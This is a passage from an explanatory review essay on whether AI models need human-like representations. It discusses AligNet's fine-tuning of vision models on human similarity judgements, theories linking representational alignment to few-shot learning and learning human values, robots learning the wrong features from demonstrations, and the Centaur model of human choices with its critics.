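For the teacher, the three exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.00, which add up to 10.04, and 7.39 divided by 10.04 is 0.74. For the student, dividing by the temperature first gives 1, 2 and 0.5, and the rest of the calculation is the same. The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities $q$ are from the teacher's $p$:

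$$\sum p \ln\frac{p}{q} \approx 0.60$$

The loss falls to zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. In this case, training would increase the similarity of lizard and dog relative to that of lizard and leaf. With soft labels, training stops raising the student's probability for "leaf" once it reaches 74 percent, whereas a single label of "leaf" would keep pushing it towards certainty.

### How human-like the models became

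The affine map raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.24 to 61.7 percent, against a noise ceiling of 66.67 percent. The students' accuracy rose from between 35 and 51 percent to between 59 and 63 percent. Because the human data behind AligNet also came from THINGS, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of judgements, called Levels, from 473 people. Its coarse triplets show three broadly different things, its fine triplets show three things of the same kind, and its class-boundary triplets show two things of one kind and one of another.

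| Triplets in Levels | Students before AligNet | Students after AligNet | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35–57% | 66–69% | 61.92% |
| Fine | 41–63% | 59–63% | 65.92% |
| Class boundary | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89.21% |

The coarse judgements improved most, as would be expected if the models had been missing broad categories. DINOv1, which had learned from unlabelled photographs, was the best model on fine triplets but didn't improve on them at all.

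The models can exceed human agreement because their target is the majority answer. Five people judged each triplet, and the researchers calculated human agreement by comparing each person's answer with the majority of the other four. If four people pick the leaf and one picks the dog, the four each match the majority of the others and the fifth doesn't, so human agreement is 80 percent. A model that picks the leaf matches the overall majority and scores 100 percent. A model that beats the human figure therefore predicts the majority answer better than one person's answer does, which is useful but isn't superhuman judgement.

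The models' uncertainty about triplets also became more like people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured people's uncertainty by how slowly they answered, and a model's by how evenly it spread its probability over the three answers. On coarse triplets, the rank correlation between response time and model uncertainty was initially between −0.01 and 0.18, and rose to between 0.48 and 0.51. Response time is only a rough measure of uncertainty, though people did answer more slowly on triplets where they disagreed more with one another.

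To test how much of this came from the human data, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher that they had not fitted to human choices. On coarse triplets, ViT-B, an ordinary image classifier, rose from 36 to 56 percent with this teacher and to 68 percent with the fitted one, so most of its gain came from copying a stronger network. DINOv2, a newer model trained without labels, fell from 57 to 49 percent with the unfitted teacher and rose to 69 percent with the fitted one, so its gain depended entirely on the human data.

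An affine map alone, with no change to the network, raised the SigLIP student from 47 to 68 percent, and the full procedure added almost nothing. The broad human categories must already have been present in the student's representations, but with too little weight to settle the choice. This partly supports the people who expect capable models to learn human concepts unaided, although finding the right weights required human data.

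### Learning from one example, and coping with unfamiliar pictures

The researchers tested whether the new structure was useful by freezing each model and training a linear classifier on its representations, using one labelled picture per class. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten collections of pictures. On photographs of pets, DINOv2's accuracy rose to 2.7 times its earlier level.

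They also tested the models on pictures that differ from the training pictures. In the BREEDS tests, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. Every model improved on these tests. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong and people don't. Even the teacher network improved on BREEDS when the researchers fine-tuned it on the triplets it had helped to make, which suggests that the human information added something that copying a strong model would not.

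The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), a press release about the project, slightly overstates the results when it says that the models showed no loss in performance. The SigLIP models became a little worse on corrupted pictures and on drawings and sculptures, and the effect on the newer SigLIP2 in such tests was negligible or harmful.

The choice of original training can also matter more than AligNet. An ordinary ViT-B classifier with AligNet reached 15.2 percent on ImageNet-A, while a survey cited in the same study gives 50 percent for a network of the same size trained on pictures with captions, though the comparison is rough because the set-ups differ. The synthetic triplets also cannot replace ordinary training. A network trained on them alone did nearly as well as the others on BREEDS, but reached only about 27 percent on ImageNet with one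 example per class, compared with 56 percent for the SigLIP student.

### Why a little alignment might be worse than none

Sucholutsky and Griffiths predict that making a model more human-like can make it a worse learner before it becomes a better one. Their theory treats teaching as communication over a noisy line. Alice can see a new object and Bob can't. Alice answers questions such as "is it closer to the lizard than to the leaf?", and Bob uses the answers to place the object in his own representation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the true answer in Bob's representation is the opposite of Alice's. Each answer then carries at most

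$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information, and Bob needs at least $1/C$ times as many answers as he would if the two agreed on everything. If they disagree on 10 percent of questions, he needs about 1.9 times as many. At 30 percent he needs 8.4 times as many, and at 50 percent no number is enough because the answers tell him nothing. Past that point his task gets easier again. If they disagree on 90 percent of questions and Bob knows it, he can reverse every answer and is back to 1.9.

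Ordinary labels can be translated into sets of such answers, so the theory predicts a U-shape, with models at either extreme learning well from a few human-labelled examples (few-shot learning) and those in the middle learning badly. Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. Few-shot learning did follow a rough U, and so did accuracy on unusual pictures, which is shown here for groups of five models.

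| Test pictures | Most aligned | Closest to average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard photographs (ImageNet-A) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and statues (ImageNet-R) | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These averages exaggerate the effect, since the groups may also differ in general ability. After a correction for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the correlation between accuracy on these pictures and the squared distance from average alignment was between 0.15 and 0.24. Alignment could predict about 20 percent of the variation in how well the models learned from one example, which is a lot for a single property of such varied models. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had judged.

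The data fit the theory only loosely. In the theory, the worst point is disagreement on exactly half the questions, but in the test it was set at the average alignment of the 491 models, which need not match that level of disagreement. Bob's trick also requires a representation that systematically reverses Alice's, and a network doesn't have one just because it is unlike people. The left side of the U may instead be due to something else about how one family of models, BEiT, was trained, since every model in that family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples.

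Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. Some poorly aligned models did well, so the claim that it isn't necessary is well supported. "Sufficient" is a strong word for a comparison of existing models. The AligNet experiments are better evidence because the researchers changed the alignment of particular networks and observed what happened. But the experiments don't rule out a dip in few-shot learning at intermediate levels of alignment. To find one, researchers would have to raise a single network's alignment in small steps and measure its few-shot learning at each step.

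### Which human judgements to use, and when

Fine-tuning on human judgements doesn't always improve classification. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned vision models on human judgements of triplets of computer-generated pictures. The models got better at counting objects, estimating depth, dividing a picture into its parts and finding other pictures of the same object. Their performance mostly held up on medical images and 3D scenes. But they got worse at classifying natural photographs, which they had been good at.

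One plausible reason AligNet mostly improved classification is that the THINGS choices depend more on what the objects are, while the triplets that Sundaram and colleagues used mainly capture visual likeness, such as similar layout or pose. A model that learns to weigh pose more heavily may become better at counting objects and estimating depth but worse at recognising that a sleeping lizard and a running one are the same kind of animal.

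The point in training at which human judgements are used may matter too. Hu, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beginning With You*, used the same kind of visual judgements to set a network's starting weights, then trained it on captioned pictures in the usual way. They report better results across 29 classification tests and two retrieval tests, all without fine-tuning. On ImageNet the advantage appeared only after about 15 passes through the training data. Perhaps human structure does less harm when later training can revise it, but nobody has established that this explains the difference from Sundaram and colleagues' result.

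Human similarity judgements also change with context, which AligNet ignores. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. An ordinary model puts the canoe and the cart together as vehicles and picks the dog as the odd one out. When people have a picture of a deer as context, they pick the canoe, because the deer makes the horse more important than the cart. Born and colleagues calculate the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ as

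$$s_{ij|c} = \tilde{x}_i^{\top} A_c\, \tilde{x}_j$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the adjusted representation of picture $i$ and $A_c$ is a matrix that a small network computes from the context picture. With a deer as context, $A_c$ gives more weight to directions that separate animals from other things.

The method improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15 percent, and it helped AligNet models as well as ordinary ones. Some improvement was almost certain because of how the test was built. The original participants had seen eight pictures around a central one and chosen the two most like it. Born and colleagues combined those two with an unchosen picture and counted the unchosen one as the odd one out. That answer depends on the central picture, which the ordinary model isn't given. Still, the gain on top of AligNet means that a single fixed arrangement of objects can't capture how people compare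 them, however well researchers fit it.

### Broad categories without human similarity data

Developers may not need similarity judgements to get human-like broad categories. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks from scratch to sort ImageNet pictures into as few as eight classes instead of the usual 1,000. To define the classes, they took an existing network's representations and found the directions along which the pictures varied most. Splitting the pictures at the median of the first direction gives two classes. Splitting on the second and third as well gives eight, so each picture's label carries at most three bits of information.

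With as few as eight classes, these networks fitted activity in higher visual areas of human and monkey brains as well as 1,000-class networks did, or better. They also fitted human similarity judgements from THINGS better than every other model in the comparison, including large ones such as CLIP and DINOv3. But when Mehta and Bonner split the pictures into classes by raw pixel values, the networks fitted brain activity worse than an untrained network did.

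This supports Muttenthaler and colleagues' diagnosis that standard training puts too much weight on fine distinctions. It also weakens the case for their remedy, since developers could get some of the same structure by changing the labels. The method still involves human influence, because the networks that supplied the classes had learned from human labels or captions. However, similar trends appeared with classes from a network trained without either. A network that learns only to separate eight classes may model human similarity judgements well but be of little use for recognising finer categories, such as lizards.

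### Multimodal language models

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that processes both pictures and text, scored 61.3 percent on the coarse triplets in Levels, about as well as a single person but below every AligNet student. Such models might be expected to need less help, since so much human knowledge is in language.

E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tried to teach such models both the human choice and a reason for it. They started from 66 dimensions that describe the THINGS choices, such as how metallic an object is. For each triplet, they removed one dimension at a time to find which one most changed the predicted choice. A language model then wrote an explanation based on that dimension. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models on the explanations and choices, mixed with general training data.

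| Qwen3-VL model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The noise ceiling here was 68.74 percent. Letting the models reason before answering produced most of the improvement, and fine-tuning then added less than one point for the largest model. However, naming the relevant dimension in the prompt lowered the 4B model's score from 53.4 to 49.0 percent, so fine-tuning did something that this information alone could not.

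The effects on general ability were mixed. Scores on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, rose by 3 to 4 points, while scores on MMBench, a broader test of visual understanding, fell by between 0.05 and 3.6 points. These changes are relative to the original models, so the general training data may account for part of either one. The explanations are a language model's account of a statistical estimate, and the people who made the choices never gave reasons. A model that learns to produce these explanations has learned a plausible way to justify human choices, which may not be how people made them.

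### Predictability and open-ended decisions

Andrew Lampinen, who worked on AligNet, says in the Max Planck Society's release that the new representations are "more human-like, and therefore more interpretable". The AligNet study doesn't test whether they are more interpretable, because its participants judged pictures and didn't predict what a model would do.

In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) developed a more direct test, in which people study one internal feature of a model and then predict where in a new picture it will become active. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) used similar measures and found that models closer to people's coarse similarity judgements also had more interpretable features. This gives Lampinen's claim some support, but a correlation across existing models can't show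 that training in human-like structure makes a model easier to understand. People who can predict where a feature will activate may also still be unable to predict what the model will decide.

The decisions in these experiments were also narrow. AligNet's students picked one of three pictures or assigned a label from a fixed list, and E and colleagues' models mostly answered test questions. A household robot that finds a lizard in the kitchen has to work out for itself what its options are, whether to act at all and when to ask someone. Grouping the lizard with dogs might make the robot more likely to treat it as something alive, but none of these studies gave a model such an open-ended decision.

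## The view that shared concepts are needed to learn human values

If a family scolds its household robot for stepping on a lizard, the robot has to work out which other acts to avoid. Nobody can give it feedback on every possible act, so it must generalize using its own sense of what is similar. If it represents lizards as similar to other animals, it will probably avoid stepping on a frog too, but if it represents them as similar to leaves, it may learn to avoid leaves and still step on the frog. Supporters of this view conclude that a machine whose sense of similarity is very different from people's will draw the wrong lessons from human feedback, however carefully people give it.

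In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align their values. The evidence comes from machines that watch what people do and from machines that act and then get feedback.

### Misreading what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way of working out what someone wants from what they do. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that it can go badly wrong when the machine assumes the person fully understands the situation. Someone who doesn't know what a bike lane is may stand in one, and a naive observer might infer that they want a bicycle to hit them.

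Their main example is Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and she doesn't know the building is unlocked. So she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

The standard method looks for rewards $R$ that would explain the path $\zeta$ that someone took:

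$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R)$$

To calculate $P(\zeta \mid R)$, it assumes that the person planned with an accurate picture $T$ of how the world works. Rane and colleagues instead infer the rewards together with $\tilde{T}$, the simplified picture that the person may have used:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

They also give an upper limit on how much performance a learner can lose by ignoring the difference. The limit is proportional to the largest gap between $T$ and $\tilde{T}$, to the largest reward, and to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. This last factor is 2 when $\gamma$ is 0.5 and 90 when it is 0.9, so a small misunderstanding can cause a large loss when someone plans far ahead. The limit describes the worst case, and the usual loss may be much smaller.

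They tested both methods on simulated walkers in mazes. Some blocks in the mazes had notches that a walker could pass through, but in two of the four scenarios the walker treated every block as solid. In the hardest scenario, the walker preferred a pink goal but could reach it without using a notch in only one of three mazes, so it went to a yellow goal in the other two. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that it preferred pink.

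When 100 people judged the same paths, 70 percent got the hardest scenario right, compared with at least 98 percent in each of the others. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard one, though each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions told them that some walkers might not notice the notches, so the result shows only that people can reason about someone else's concepts when prompted.

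The joint method had the full map and could also allow for the possibility that the walker was using a simpler one, so it didn't need to share the walker's concepts. This supports the claim that a machine must be able to represent how people see a situation, which is weaker than the claim that its own representations must be organised like theirs. The researchers also specified which simplification to consider. They acknowledge that in a real kitchen a person might be ignoring countless more features.

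### Robots that learn the wrong feature

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than 100 papers on robot learning and traces many failures to a mismatch between the features that matter to people and those the robot represents. For example, a person showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee chooses each movement based on what they care about, such as keeping the mug upright. The robot has to explain these movements with whatever features it has.

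*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) gives an example. People guided a robot arm to keep a cup away from their bodies so that coffee wouldn't spill on their clothes. The robot had no feature for the person's body, but distance from a laptop happened to fit the movements, so it learned to stay away from the laptop.

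More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learning to make coffee always sees the cup beside a bowl. If the bowl is always 20 centimetres to the right of the cup, then "reach for the cup" and "reach 20 centimetres to the left of the bowl" produce the same movement, and no number of such demonstrations can show the robot which one is intended. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) reports a similar failure with corrections to a robot's movements. From these corrections, every model learned to associate a feature with the area where a laptop and a cup had first stood, rather than with the laptop itself.

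Bobu and colleagues define how well a robot's representation $\phi_R$ is aligned with a person's representation $\phi_H$ as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_s \lVert F^{\top}\phi_R(s) - \phi_H(s) \rVert^2 - \lambda \dim(\phi_R)$$

The first term is the error left by the best linear map $F$ from the robot's representation to the person's, summed over situations $s$. The second penalizes each dimension the robot uses, because irrelevant dimensions give it more chances to learn something like the position of the bowl. Since $F$ can stretch the space, a representation from which the person's features are easy to recover could score well here and still score badly on RSA.

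The structure also has to be accurate. In one experiment they review, a robot had only a third as much error when it used features that people had taught it one at a time as when it used its raw observations. This advantage disappeared when the taught features were noisy.

Researchers have tried several remedies. The robot in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) estimates how well its existing features explain a person's input, and asks the person to teach it a new feature if that estimate falls below a threshold. This check could easily miss the laptop mistake, because one of the robot's existing features explained the demonstrations well. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses people's preferences to adjust how a robot represents camera images, so nobody has to define the features by hand.

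Better data can sometimes be enough. In a task from *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the training data, each movement had appeared more often with one background colour, and the robot's choices came to depend on the colour. Without comparing the robot's representations with a person's, the researchers traced its failures to particular demonstrations and rebalanced the data. The robot then succeeded 84 percent of the time.

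### How a lesson spreads from two examples

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, study machines that learn from feedback on their own actions. They imagine a robot that is penalized for stealing candy. Ideally, it would learn from this to avoid other acts that people consider harmful in a similar way, without trying them first.

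They model the learner with Gaussian process regression, which predicts the score of a new act from its similarity to acts with known scores. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, with weights that make the same formula reproduce the known scores exactly.

Suppose two acts have scores $y_0$ and $y_1$. Each has similarity $\sigma^2$ to itself and $c_p$ to the other, so the weights $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ must satisfy

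$$\sigma^2\alpha_0 + c_p\alpha_1 = y_0, \qquad c_p\alpha_0 + \sigma^2\alpha_1 = y_1$$

Adding the two equations gives $(\sigma^2 + c_p)(\alpha_0 + \alpha_1) = y_0 + y_1$. If a new act has similarity $c_g$ to both, its predicted score is $c_g(\alpha_0 + \alpha_1)$, which equals

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c_g\,(y_0 + y_1)}{\sigma^2 + c_p}$$

Suppose the two acts are stealing candy and stealing a coin, each with a score of −2, and that $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $c_p = 0.5$. The new act is taking money from a purse. A learner that rates this act's similarity to each theft as 0.6 predicts a score of −1.6. A learner that rates it as 0.1 predicts about −0.27, treating a harmful act as nearly neutral. Both learners score the two original thefts correctly, so testing them only on those thefts would not reveal the difference.

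The same steps work for $n$ scored acts. If each has similarity 1 to itself and $c_p$ to every other, adding up the $n$ equations gives $[1 + (n-1)c_p]\sum\alpha_i = \sum y_i$, and therefore

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c_g \sum y_i}{1 + (n-1)\,c_p}$$

The paper prints a different formula for this case, but it doesn't match the paper's own two-example result when $n = 2$.

If every score is −2, ten examples lower the second learner's estimate only from −0.27 to −0.36, and no number of examples can lower it below −0.4. To correct the learner, people would have to give feedback on acts it represents as more similar to the new one, or on the new act itself, perhaps after it has done harm.

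Mistakes about how the old acts relate to each other matter too. If the first learner thought that the two thefts had nothing in common ($c_p = 0$), it would count them as separate evidence and predict −2.4 instead of −1.6, a change of 0.8. An equally large mistake about $c_g$ changed the prediction by 1.33. Wynn and colleagues conclude that mistakes about how new acts relate to old ones do more damage, but this needn't hold with many examples. With similarities of 0.6 and 0.5, small mistakes about $c_p$ matter more once there are more than 11 scored acts.

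The theory measures error as the distance from the prediction of a learner that judges similarity as people do. That prediction may differ from what people think of a new act. For example, taking a free sample looks a lot like stealing candy but harms nobody, so such a learner might wrongly avoid it.

### The experiments with fifty actions

Wynn and colleagues tested the theory on 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver or buying a coffee. They asked 200 people how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, which the paper calls values, including morality, honesty and fairness.

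Twenty language models each produced a table of similarities between the actions for a learner to use. The researchers kept these tables fixed, so a learner could change its predictions but not its representation. They measured representational alignment as the rank correlation between a model's table and the human one. The correlations ranged from only 0.06 to 0.40.

The task is a multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards.

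1. The learner may use 25 of the 50 actions, and at each step it sees ten of them.
2. It chooses by Thompson sampling. For each action it draws a score at random from its current estimate of what the score might be, then takes the action with the highest draw. This makes it try uncertain actions as well as those that look best.
3. It receives the human score for that action, plus a little random noise, and updates its predictions.
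4. After 1,000 steps it stops learning and has to choose among the other 25 actions in the same way.

An action counts as bad if people scored it below 50. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times for each model. This table shows how representational alignment correlates with average reward and with the number of bad actions.

| Value | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions among new ones |
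|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
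| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

On new actions, better-aligned learners did better for every value except difficulty. The researchers suspect difficulty is an exception because it depends so much on the individual.

During learning, however, better-aligned learners took more bad actions for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues explain that these learners took more actions just below the cut-off for bad actions but far fewer very bad ones, which fits their higher average reward. Still, the number of bad actions was one of the paper's two measures of safe learning, and it worsened for several of the values that matter most.

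The paper also reports very small p-values for most of these correlations. With only 20 models, a correlation of 0.13 could easily arise by chance, so the tests must have counted repeated runs as separate data points. Repeated runs with the same similarity table provide little evidence about whether another well-aligned model would do better.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed the alignment directly. The researchers mixed increasing proportions of the human similarities into each model's own, and every model improved on every measure. They also tested a learner whose similarities were based only on the length of each description. It took 594 bad actions in 1,000 steps while learning morality, compared with 38 for a learner with human similarities. When the reward was the length of the description, the length-based learner did better during learning, but not on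 new actions.

In earlier simulations, learners with poor enough alignment did worse than one that used no similarities. But the researchers calculated the "human" similarities from the moral scores themselves, so two actions were similar exactly when they were equally moral. This guaranteed much of the benefit of alignment.

### Similar on average, or similar where it matters

A correlation over all pairs of actions can hide serious mistakes. Fifty actions make 1,225 pairs, and any one action appears in 49 of them, or 4 percent. Suppose a model matched people perfectly except that it placed "steal a quarter from the store keeper" at random. Its similarities would still correlate with people's at about 0.96, but it might learn nothing about this act from penalties for other dishonest ones.

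The results suggest that some pairs matter more than others. For morality, alignment on just the pairs that link old actions to new ones correlated at 0.77 with reward on the new actions, compared with 0.63 for alignment over all pairs. A developer using representational alignment as a safety check would therefore need to know which comparisons matter before choosing the test items.

The bandit learners were also much simpler than current AI systems, and they couldn't revise their representations. When nine chat models did the task in words, alignment correlated only weakly with reward (0.10) and immoral actions (−0.16). Even the worst model averaged fewer than three immoral actions. The models had probably learned to make such judgements in earlier training, so the task was too easy to test the theory.

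Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied how training a language model on one value affects its choices on others. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic, an AI company, wrote for its Claude models. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, and measured how each model's choices shifted on all 66. To predict the shifts, they tried several measures of how similarly a model represents two values. One measure took the difference in the model's internal activity between answers that support a value and answers that oppose it, then compared these differences across values.

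The best such measures had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual spread, out of a maximum of about 0.89 for any measure of this type. Similarity between written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05. This is good evidence that lessons spread partly through a model's own similarities, which developers can't infer just from how they word the values. But Liu and colleagues didn't compare the models' similarities with people's, so the study doesn't show that more human-like similarities would make lessons spread in better ways.

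### A prerequisite or a help

In *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths call representational alignment a prerequisite for value alignment and cite the bandit study in support. But in that study, which they wrote with Wynn, they call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)". It can't be sufficient, if only because a system may learn what people value and still not act on it.

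The weaker wording fits the evidence better. To show that alignment is a prerequisite, researchers would have to find that poorly aligned learners fail however much feedback they get. The Gaussian-process learner with alien similarities doesn't fail this way, because it can learn the right score for any act that people have scored. But it has difficulty with acts nobody has scored yet, and it may have to do something harmful before it can learn that people object.

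## The view that human decisions should be copied directly

Developers could also ignore representations and train a system on records of what people decide. A robot trained on thousands of examples of people dealing with lizards in kitchens might carry one outside. On this view, the goal is behavioural alignment alone, so it makes no difference whether the robot represents lizards as similar to dogs or to leaves. The most ambitious attempt so far is Centaur, a language model that predicts what people choose in psychology experiments.

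### How Centaur works

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including each participant's choices. The resulting data set, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. In one experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. In another, they steer spaceships in search of treasure. Psych-101 also includes the odd-one-out task, with object names instead of pictures.

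During training, the model reads a transcript and predicts each key that the participant pressed. Only these predictions count towards the loss, so the model isn't rewarded for reciting instructions. The score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), averaged over $T$ choices:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t(\text{the person's choice})$$

Lower is better. Guessing between two options scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

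Binz and colleagues left Llama's own weights unchanged and added small trainable parts called low-rank adapters. Apart from a constant scaling factor, an adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has only eight columns and $A$ only eight rows. If $W$ has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together hold 131,072. Across the whole model, the adapters added 0.15 percent to the number of parameters, and training took about five days on one graphics processor. Almost everything in Centaur therefore comes from Llama's earlier training on text.

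### New participants and new tasks

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They compared it with Llama and with models psychologists designed for each task. They then tested on experiments that differed from those in the training data.

| Test (NLL) | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
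| Spaceship game retold with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines, three instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new participants, these scores mean that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

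The altered tasks differ in how far they depart from Psych-101. Psych-101 already included games with two slot machines and with more than three, so a game with three is only slightly different. Logical reasoning is much less similar, and the result is harder to interpret. The questions were based on the American law school admission test, which offers five answers per question. If every response in the experiment was a choice among five, assigning equal probability to each answer would score 1.61, and Centaur would have improved on Llama without doing better than guessing.

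Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur's internal activity predicts brain activity better than Llama's does, even though they never trained it on brain data. They used functional MRI scans of 94 people playing a game like the spaceship one, with cover stories that were new to Centaur. For each brain region, they fitted a regression to predict its activity from one layer of the model, and Centaur consistently did better than Llama. In a second data set, from five people reading 1,000 short sentences, Centaur's advantage was only 0.007 when pooled over layers and was not significant in any single layer.

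The first result is decent evidence that training on choices can make a model's internal activity more like the brain's. But it comes from one kind of game, and it has the same limits as the study of podcast listeners, which also relied on a fitted prediction.

### Taking away the instructions

If Centaur predicts choices by understanding the task, its predictions should get much worse without a description of the task. Liu and Ding (2025) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. In one condition they removed the instructions, in another they removed everything except the keys people had pressed, and in a third they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J.

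Centaur's predictions got worse each time. But it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when it had no instructions or was given the misleading order, and on two of the four when it had only the keys. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat a choice. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. It found that Centaur could beat specialised models on some tasks without being given the task at all, but lost to them on others without the history of choices. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that Centaur's developers had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's study by the time the article was published.

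The misleading instruction is a weaker test than it seems. The transcripts still showed people pressing other keys, so a good model of those people should predict that they would keep ignoring the instruction. The results with only the key presses are more worrying, though they cover few tasks.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the charge much more widely. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, then removed information from the transcripts in stages for eight of them, across 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

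$$R = \frac{\ln k - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{reduced}}}{\ln k - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options, so $\ln k$ is the NLL of guessing at random. With two options, a model whose NLL rises from 0.44 to 0.48 keeps about 84 percent of its advantage over random guessing.

| What the model could read | Average $R$ |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
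| The available answers, past choices, and vague phrases such as "some points" in place of what people saw and won | −0.12 |
| The available answers and past choices only | −0.26 |

The models clearly used what participants had seen and what had happened to them. Oh and Gobet also tested two of Xie and Zhu's tasks, and Xie and Zhu's finding held up on those two but not on average across tasks. The shortcut therefore seems real for some tasks but a poor description of the models' behaviour overall.

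A model with no useful information could still score zero by giving every option the same probability. The models with negative scores must have given high probabilities to wrong options, perhaps because the altered transcripts were unlike anything in their training data. The fall from 0.84 to −0.12 may therefore exaggerate how much the models depend on the missing content.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions in the odd-one-out task, where the triplets are independent. It did change them, as it should, in a task where each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

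### Predicting a choice and making one

A model can predict people well and still behave unlike them when it acts on its own. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give the example of a person choosing between two slot machines, where the better machine becomes the worse one after 50 trials. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will be right most of the time, because it sees each choice the person made and is wrong mainly when the person switches. If the same model plays alone, it repeats its own last choice and may stay with the first machine forever.

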